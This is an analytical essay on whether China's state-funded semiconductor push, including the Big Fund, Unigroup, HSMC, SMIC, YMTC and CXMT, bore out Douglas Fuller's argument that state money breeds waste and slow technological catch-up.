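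According to Qin, the court found that Zhao had let companies controlled by an associate, Li Luyuan, cheaply buy property that should have gone to Unigroup, causing a loss of more than 470 million yuan. It also found that he had given profitable business to Li and others, or overpaid Li's companies for managing construction, which cost the state more than 890 million yuan, and that cheap leases had cost a listed company another 46 million.

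These sums add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, or roughly 1.4 per cent of Unigroup's 100 billion yuan in debts. Zhao's crimes were serious, but they can't explain why Unigroup collapsed. They also had little to do with making chips, since they mainly concerned a science park on the edge of Beijing and a campus for YMTC.

Zhao's case was part of a wider crackdown centred on the Big Fund, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). Police arrested Gao Songtao, a former vice-president of the fund's manager, in November 2021. In July 2022 the authorities announced investigations of Lu Jun, the manager's former president, and Ding Wenwu, who had run the fund itself. Six other senior figures followed, according to TechNode's *Zhang Xin to head up China's semiconductor Big Fund* (2023). The Wire China also lists the minister for industry,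 Xiao Yaqing, among those detained that summer.

The Communist Party later expelled Lu, the South China Morning Post reported. He and Ding were still awaiting trial when China Policy wrote its undated note, *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether corruption changed which companies the fund chose, so the investigations alone are weak evidence that it invested badly.

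In November 2023, a Ningbo court sentenced two former executives of an SMIC subsidiary to four years for embezzlement, according to TechNode's *Chinese chip company NSI's former executives sentenced to four years for embezzlement* (2024). SMIC was Fuller's leading hybrid, so embezzlement also happens at the type of firm he considers better run.

### Fraud, waste and ordinary failure

Fuller's argument is mainly about waste, where people spend money honestly but badly when somebody else bears the loss. Waste differs from fraud, which is taking money by deception, and from a sensible bet that fails.

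If 36Kr is right, HSMC was mostly a fraud, and it doesn't fit Fuller's types of firm well. On paper it was 90 per cent private, but the private firms in his book were short of cash, while HSMC received billions from the government that owned the other tenth. It didn't get a lasting rescue either, since the district closed it within months of taking over.

Fuller's framework explains the district's behavior better than the company's. The district's officials were spending public money and had the career motive to invest that his book describes. A chip investor told 36Kr that local governments see everyone else making chips and ask why they can't do it too.

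HSMC also points to a problem that soft budget constraints don't cover. When many local governments invest separately, a bad project only has to get past the least careful one. Cao failed in at least four cities before he reached Wuhan, so officials elsewhere may have screened him properly. If each city has a 90 per cent chance of turning away a fraudster and he tries ten cities, the chance that at least one accepts him is about 65 per cent.

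Unigroup fits Fuller's argument much better. A state body controlled it, state lenders kept financing it, and its status helped it borrow from other lenders. The Taipei Times (2022) argued that prestige makes loans easier to get and can lead a company to borrow too much. Unigroup's net debt reached 125 per cent of its shareholders' equity, and it had 286 subsidiaries.

The best evidence is that Unigroup lost access to the bond market soon after the university started to leave. This suggests that lenders had been relying more on the university than on the business, though they may also have noticed how fast the debts were growing. The state didn't save the owners, but the expectation of a rescue is enough to soften a company's budget constraint.

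YMTC is the main difficulty for this reading. Unigroup's money helped build it, and in 2023 Fuller described it as China's leading producer of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones. The merger of Spreadtrum and RDA also produced Unisoc, the largest independent phone-chip company in mainland China. Unigroup could therefore go bankrupt while parts of it were learning to make good products. Its default is strong evidence of reckless borrowing, but it doesn't show much about whether firms learn, which is the subject of Fuller's argument.

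Other failed fabs are harder to classify. Boyd's translation lists a $10 billion project in Chengdu that shut down in May 2020 after two years and a $3 billion one in Nanjing that went bankrupt that July, but gives no cause for either. Industry insiders told 36Kr that outsiders often can't tell whether a project failed because of dishonest investors, meddling officials or technical trouble, partly because local governments prefer to absorb the loss quietly. This makes it risky to count failed fabs as proof of any one theory.

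### Beijing's response

In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, told local governments to assess the risks of big chip projects more carefully. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, complained of companies with no experience, technology or talent. The agency also set out the principle that whoever supports a project must answer for any major losses or serious risks.

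This rule is a sensible remedy for part of the problem Fuller describes, because it tries to make officials bear some of the consequences of a bad decision. But it depends on local governments admitting to failures that they have strong reasons to hide. 36Kr's investigation, published three months later, names no official who had been held accountable for HSMC. The rule could also make officials too cautious, and it is in tension with Beijing's more recent support for risk-tolerant patient capital.

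### Are some losses the price of building an industry?

36Kr's journalists didn't think HSMC discredited China's whole chip effort. They pointed out that the country's solar and electric-car industries also went through subsidies, bubbles and fraud before becoming world leaders. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24 Semiconductors China's Industrial Policy Steamroller in Motion* goes further and calls overcapacity "intentional inefficiency". It says the state tolerates duplicate projects for a time, then weeds out the weaker firms and turns the winners into national champions. The Hoover Institution calls China's record on chip policy mixed, and also expects the country to sustain great losses while it adjusts its approach.

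The industry grew quickly while these projects were failing. Its sales rose from 301.5 billion yuan in 2014 to more than 1,000 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. HSMC's 15.3 billion yuan is small by comparison. This growth doesn't refute Fuller, who expected the industry to keep expanding.

A weakness of the comparison with solar panels and electric cars is that people choose those industries because they succeeded. A fair test would also include industries where China spent heavily and got little back.

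The argument works best for failed projects that leave something useful behind, as Unigroup did with YMTC. It is much weaker for the billions that went missing at HSMC, because that money paid for no training or construction. HSMC's engineers still kept their skills when it closed, and Chiang became vice-chairman of SMIC in December 2020, six months after he resigned from HSMC.

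## Has the money bought technological capability?

The money has bought some capability. Companies with heavy state backing now make 7nm phone processors and sell memory chips around the world. Fuller was too pessimistic about memory in particular. But these companies' products still tend to cost more to make or use more power than the best foreign ones, and China's most advanced fabs depend on imported machines.

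### Fuller's statistical study

In April 2023 Fuller presented a paper at Georgetown on whether China's main chip policies of this century, including the 2014 programme behind the Big Fund, had raised investment in capital equipment, total production, export volumes and relative export prices. According to Georgetown University, he found that the evidence fitted the critics' view of these policies as expensive plans that raise production "without yielding much technological catch-up".

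One of Fuller's two methods, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before a policy and measures how far the real figures depart from it. For example, if a hypothetical country makes 100 million chips in year one, 110 million in year two and 120 million in year three, and then starts a chip fund, the old trend would give 140 million in year five. If the country makes 180 million that year, the method attributes the extra 40 million to the fund.

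Other factors, such as a worldwide boom in phones, could have raised output in the same years. Difference-in-differences tries to remove their influence by comparing the country with a similar one that has no fund. Suppose output rose by 60 million between years three and five in the country with the fund, and by 30 million in the other. The estimated effect of the fund is then the difference, 30 million. This estimate is right only if output in both countries would have grown by the same amount without the fund. A good match is hard to find for chips, because Taiwan and South Korea support their chipmakers too.

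Of the four outcomes, relative export prices come closest to measuring quality. If the invented country's chips sold for half the foreign price before the fund and still do afterwards, the country is making more chips, but foreign buyers don't seem to think they are any better. Fuller's result appears to be of this kind. Georgetown's summary gives no estimates, so it doesn't show how large the effects were or what he compared China with. There is also little other research to check the result against. Schindowski and colleagues describe the systematic study of Chinese industrial policy as "still in its infancy".

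### What export prices miss

Many Chinese chips never appear in export statistics. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that customers in China supplied 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Huawei sells a phone abroad with an SMIC processor inside, customs officials record it as a phone export rather than a chip export. Export figures also include chips from foreign-owned fabs in China, which are weak evidence of what Chinese companies can do.

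Prices also rise in a shortage, whatever the quality. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers and phones), raised its average price by about 57 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 while shipping only 11 per cent more memory, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. Its prices were then only 5 to 10 per cent below those of the market leaders, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Price is a poor measure of how far CXMT has caught up, since Wang and colleagues estimate that it spends over 30 per cent more than the leaders to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard type.

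Export prices could therefore understate SMIC's progress and overstate CXMT's. Fuller's data also end no later than early 2023, and it takes years to get a new fab running well.

### What Fuller expected

In his 2019 chapter, Fuller thought China's policies were unlikely to bring its chipmakers to the global frontier. In 2021 he cited an estimate that, before 2026, a fab using only Chinese equipment wouldn't be able to make even 90nm chips, a generation from the early 2000s. He made his most specific forecasts in his November 2023 article, and they depended on how strictly Washington licensed exports of chip equipment.

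| Company | Strict controls | Some licences |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC (processors) | falls back from 7nm to 14nm as its machines wear out | keeps 7nm and perhaps expands it, with 5nm possible |
| CXMT (DRAM) | probably fails to reach 18nm | could reach 18nm |
| YMTC (flash memory) | stalls | also stalls, since Washington would probably stay strict with it |

He thought either of these much more likely than generally loose licensing.

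Fuller was right that output would grow. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity to make mature and commodity chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. China now has about half the world's capacity to make these chips.

### SMIC

SMIC now makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, the third generation of its 7nm process, rather than falling back to 14nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took the chip apart and found that SMIC packs circuitry about as densely as TSMC does with N6, a refined 7nm process. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, though each extra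 pass adds cost and another chance of error.

The finished chip performs about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years earlier, but it does worse on power efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer (whole-number) work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. That is more than five times as much work per watt, although part of the difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. TechInsights' separate analysis of the same chip, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, found that the process is much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

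To catch up, SMIC has to advance faster than TSMC. In 2021 SMIC was at 14nm and TSMC at 5nm, with two generations, 10nm and 7nm, between them. SMIC is now at 7nm, and TSMC has developed a 2nm process called N2, which the German broadcaster DW mentions. Two generations, 5nm and 3nm, still lie between them. By this rough count, SMIC has kept pace with TSMC but hasn't narrowed the gap. That is still more progress than Fuller's strict scenario allowed for, especially without EUV.

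SMIC can also make these chips in quantity. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). But SMIC doesn't have enough capacity to meet demand. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia's AI chips than any weakness in Chinese chip design.

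SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which doesn't look like the low returns Fuller predicted in 2019. But some of the unexpected demand was for power-management, controller and specialty memory chips used in AI equipment. Companies usually make these chips on older processes, so the profit isn't good evidence of SMIC's progress at 7nm.

### The memory makers

Fuller's forecast for YMTC looks clearly wrong. The American controls of October 2022 covered equipment for making flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells. YMTC now mass-produces flash with 267 layers and plans to go beyond 300, according to the technology site TweakTown. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 14 per cent of world shipments, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix. Caixin's *YMTC Overtakes Kioxia by Shipments to Rank No. 3 in Global* (2026) reports that it ranked fifth by revenue. TweakTown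 attributes the lower revenue ranking to YMTC's focus on consumer products.

Fuller made this forecast conditional on the restrictions holding. YMTC may have obtained foreign machines despite them, or Chinese toolmakers may have improved faster than he expected. He had pointed out that flash memory doesn't need the most advanced lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest.

CXMT has grown even faster. Its share of world DRAM revenue was below 1 per cent in 2023, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). It rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, then slipped to 9 per cent in the third quarter.

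CXMT's revenue that quarter was 118.71 billion yuan, about seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports that the whole DRAM market had grown 369 per cent, mostly because prices rose. If CXMT had only kept its old share, its revenue would still have risen nearly fivefold.

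CXMT has also made technical progress. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory in some of Huawei's phones, made on a process roughly level with the one its rivals call 1z. That is two generations beyond the 18nm process that Fuller thought CXMT might not reach. Samsung has shipped the generation after 1z in volume since 2022. Ma (2026) reported in Chinese state media, in *China's chip push gains momentum*, that CXMT announced mass production on a newer, fifth-generation process in September 2026.

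CXMT still produces less memory for its factory capacity than its rivals do. Wang and colleagues put its share of world capacity in 2025 at 11 to 13 per cent, but its share of memory shipped at 9 per cent. It also makes little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that AI processors need. At the end of 2025, it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM.

The next fall in memory prices will be a harder test for CXMT. Suppose the leaders can make a given amount of memory for $1.00 and CXMT for $1.30. At a price of $2.00 they all profit, but at $1.20 CXMT loses money while the leaders still profit. CXMT lost money every year until 2025.

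### Is CXMT a counterexample?

CXMT is awkward for Fuller's argument because it developed technological capability despite having so much of what he thinks makes firms weak. State investors from the city of Hefei supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for its first phase. They stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses, and even after its first annual profit CXMT had an accumulated deficit of 36.65 billion yuan. Its managers could reasonably have expected Hefei to keep paying, which is a soft budget constraint.

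Fuller could reply that much of CXMT's knowledge came from abroad. The company licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, one of Qimonda's senior engineers. CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, had worked in Silicon Valley, and another executive had built a career at American chip companies. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. In these respects CXMT resembles the hybrid firms that Fuller admires.

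But CXMT had the foreign knowledge without the discipline of offshore investors. Its record suggests that experienced people and strong competitors can make up for a soft budget constraint, at least where customers can easily compare products. It also suggests that a private investor with a deadline might have given up too early. One company can't show how often such patience works, and HSMC's local backers lost their money.

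### Chinese toolmakers

The evidence on equipment is older and more mixed. Fuller's 2023 article put Chinese companies' share of the world equipment market at less than 3 per cent in 2021. But they were growing quickly at home, and their share of Chinese foundries' purchases of deposition machines rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022.

Chinese equipment makers did best in simple fabs. At GTA, a state-controlled foundry that makes mature chips, they supplied about 87 per cent of etching equipment in those ten months. At YMTC, a more advanced company, they supplied about 21 per cent in 2021. They had almost nothing to offer in lithography or in process control, the machines that find faults and help engineers raise the yield.

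In October 2023 Reuters reported a much higher figure, citing an estimate by the Chinese investment bank Huatai that Chinese toolmakers were winning almost half of all orders that year. Fuller checked the original report and found that it counted machines rather than their value and left out most of the advanced fabs. To illustrate with invented prices, if a fab buys nine cleaning machines from Chinese suppliers for $1 million each and one lithography machine from abroad for $50 million, the Chinese share is 90 per cent by number but 15 per cent by value.

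Fuller told Kuo that Chinese toolmakers might face a "Galapagos effect", supplying older fabs at home while the rest of the world moved on. One reason is that toolmakers learn from their customers. The American company KLA improves its measuring machines with data from the world's most advanced fabs, and a Chinese competitor can't get that data. This isolation is less severe now that YMTC and SMIC have progressed, because a Chinese toolmaker can learn from fairly advanced customers at home.

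### Did foreign machines make the difference?

Fuller argued in 2023 that SMIC's 7nm chip was "a direct result of loose licensing". An industry source told him that the US Commerce Department was approving equipment sales with little regard for its own technical limits. SMIC's orders for its older fabs also included machines that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Intermediaries, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts.

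More recent evidence supports Fuller on lithography machines. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, SMIC and Huawei still acquire older foreign machines and adapt them for advanced chips. In *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) also say older equipment has helped China narrow the gap in AI hardware. The institute published both pieces, so they aren't independent confirmations.

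Foreign machines were probably necessary, since no Chinese company could supply the lithography equipment, but they clearly weren't enough. HSMC had an advanced ASML machine and never made a chip. Besides the machines, SMIC needed money for a costly manufacturing process and engineers who could get it to work.

The best evidence of SMIC's own skill is its progress after reaching 7nm. By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, it made the standard blocks of circuitry about 9.5 per cent smaller in each direction between the second and third generations of the process, so about 22 per cent more of them fit in the same area. SMIC did this without EUV, partly through a space-saving way of connecting transistors that TSMC's N6 doesn't use. It may also have had newer DUV machines, but buying a machine isn't enough to achieve this sort of improvement.

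Huawei may also have helped SMIC. Before the sanctions, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, so its engineers knew what a leading foundry could do. Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find that chipmaking knowledge crosses borders, probably in part through the design companies and suppliers that work with foundries. If Huawei brought such knowledge to SMIC, American sanctions encouraged the transfer by leaving Huawei no alternative to SMIC.

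All this weakens the idea that SMIC would learn more slowly as the state's role grew. SMIC's progress fits better with the narrower claim that state support does harm when it replaces demanding customers, because SMIC still had a very demanding one in Huawei.

### The case that the policy worked

Writing in 2025 for IGCC, a University of California research institute, Ming-yen Ho argues that analysts are now reassessing the policy's apparent waste. Subsidised suppliers give chip buyers cheaper inputs, and subsidised buyers give suppliers a reason to expand. As production grows, companies learn and their costs fall. Ho credits local governments with nurturing competitive companies such as CXMT, "setting aside a few headline-grabbing failures".

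This is a serious challenge to Fuller because it treats production as a route to capability. Suppose a company's cost per chip falls by 20 per cent each time the total number of chips it has made doubles. A newcomer that goes from 1 million to 8 million chips doubles its total three times and cuts its cost per chip by almost half, while an established rival that goes from 100 million to 200 million in the same period cuts its own by only a fifth. A study that ended early would find more production but little catch-up, even if the newcomer was going to catch up later.

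The failed projects should still be counted, since the public paid for them too. Competition between local governments, which Ho emphasizes, doesn't explain the memory makers very well. Fuller noted in 2023 that CXMT was China's only producer of DRAM and YMTC its only producer of the main kind of flash memory. Their toughest competitors were foreign. Schindowski and colleagues even count destructive competition among local governments as one of China's problems.

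The Chinese analysts cited by Institut Montaigne defend deliberate duplication, which could work for products that many firms can make independently. It works less well for AI chips, because 15 companies are competing for the same limited capacity at SMIC and another design company doesn't increase the supply of wafers. The argument is also hard to test unless officials say beforehand how much duplication they want and when they will stop paying for it.

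Fuller doesn't seem to have published a reassessment. His latest publication listed by Copenhagen Business School is a Nikkei Asia article from June 2024, before CXMT's first annual profit and SMIC's N+3 chips. But he had never dismissed state money altogether. In his 2023 interview with Kuo, he counted government support among China's strengths and said that America lacked the patient capital of South Korea or, "albeit much more inefficiently, China".
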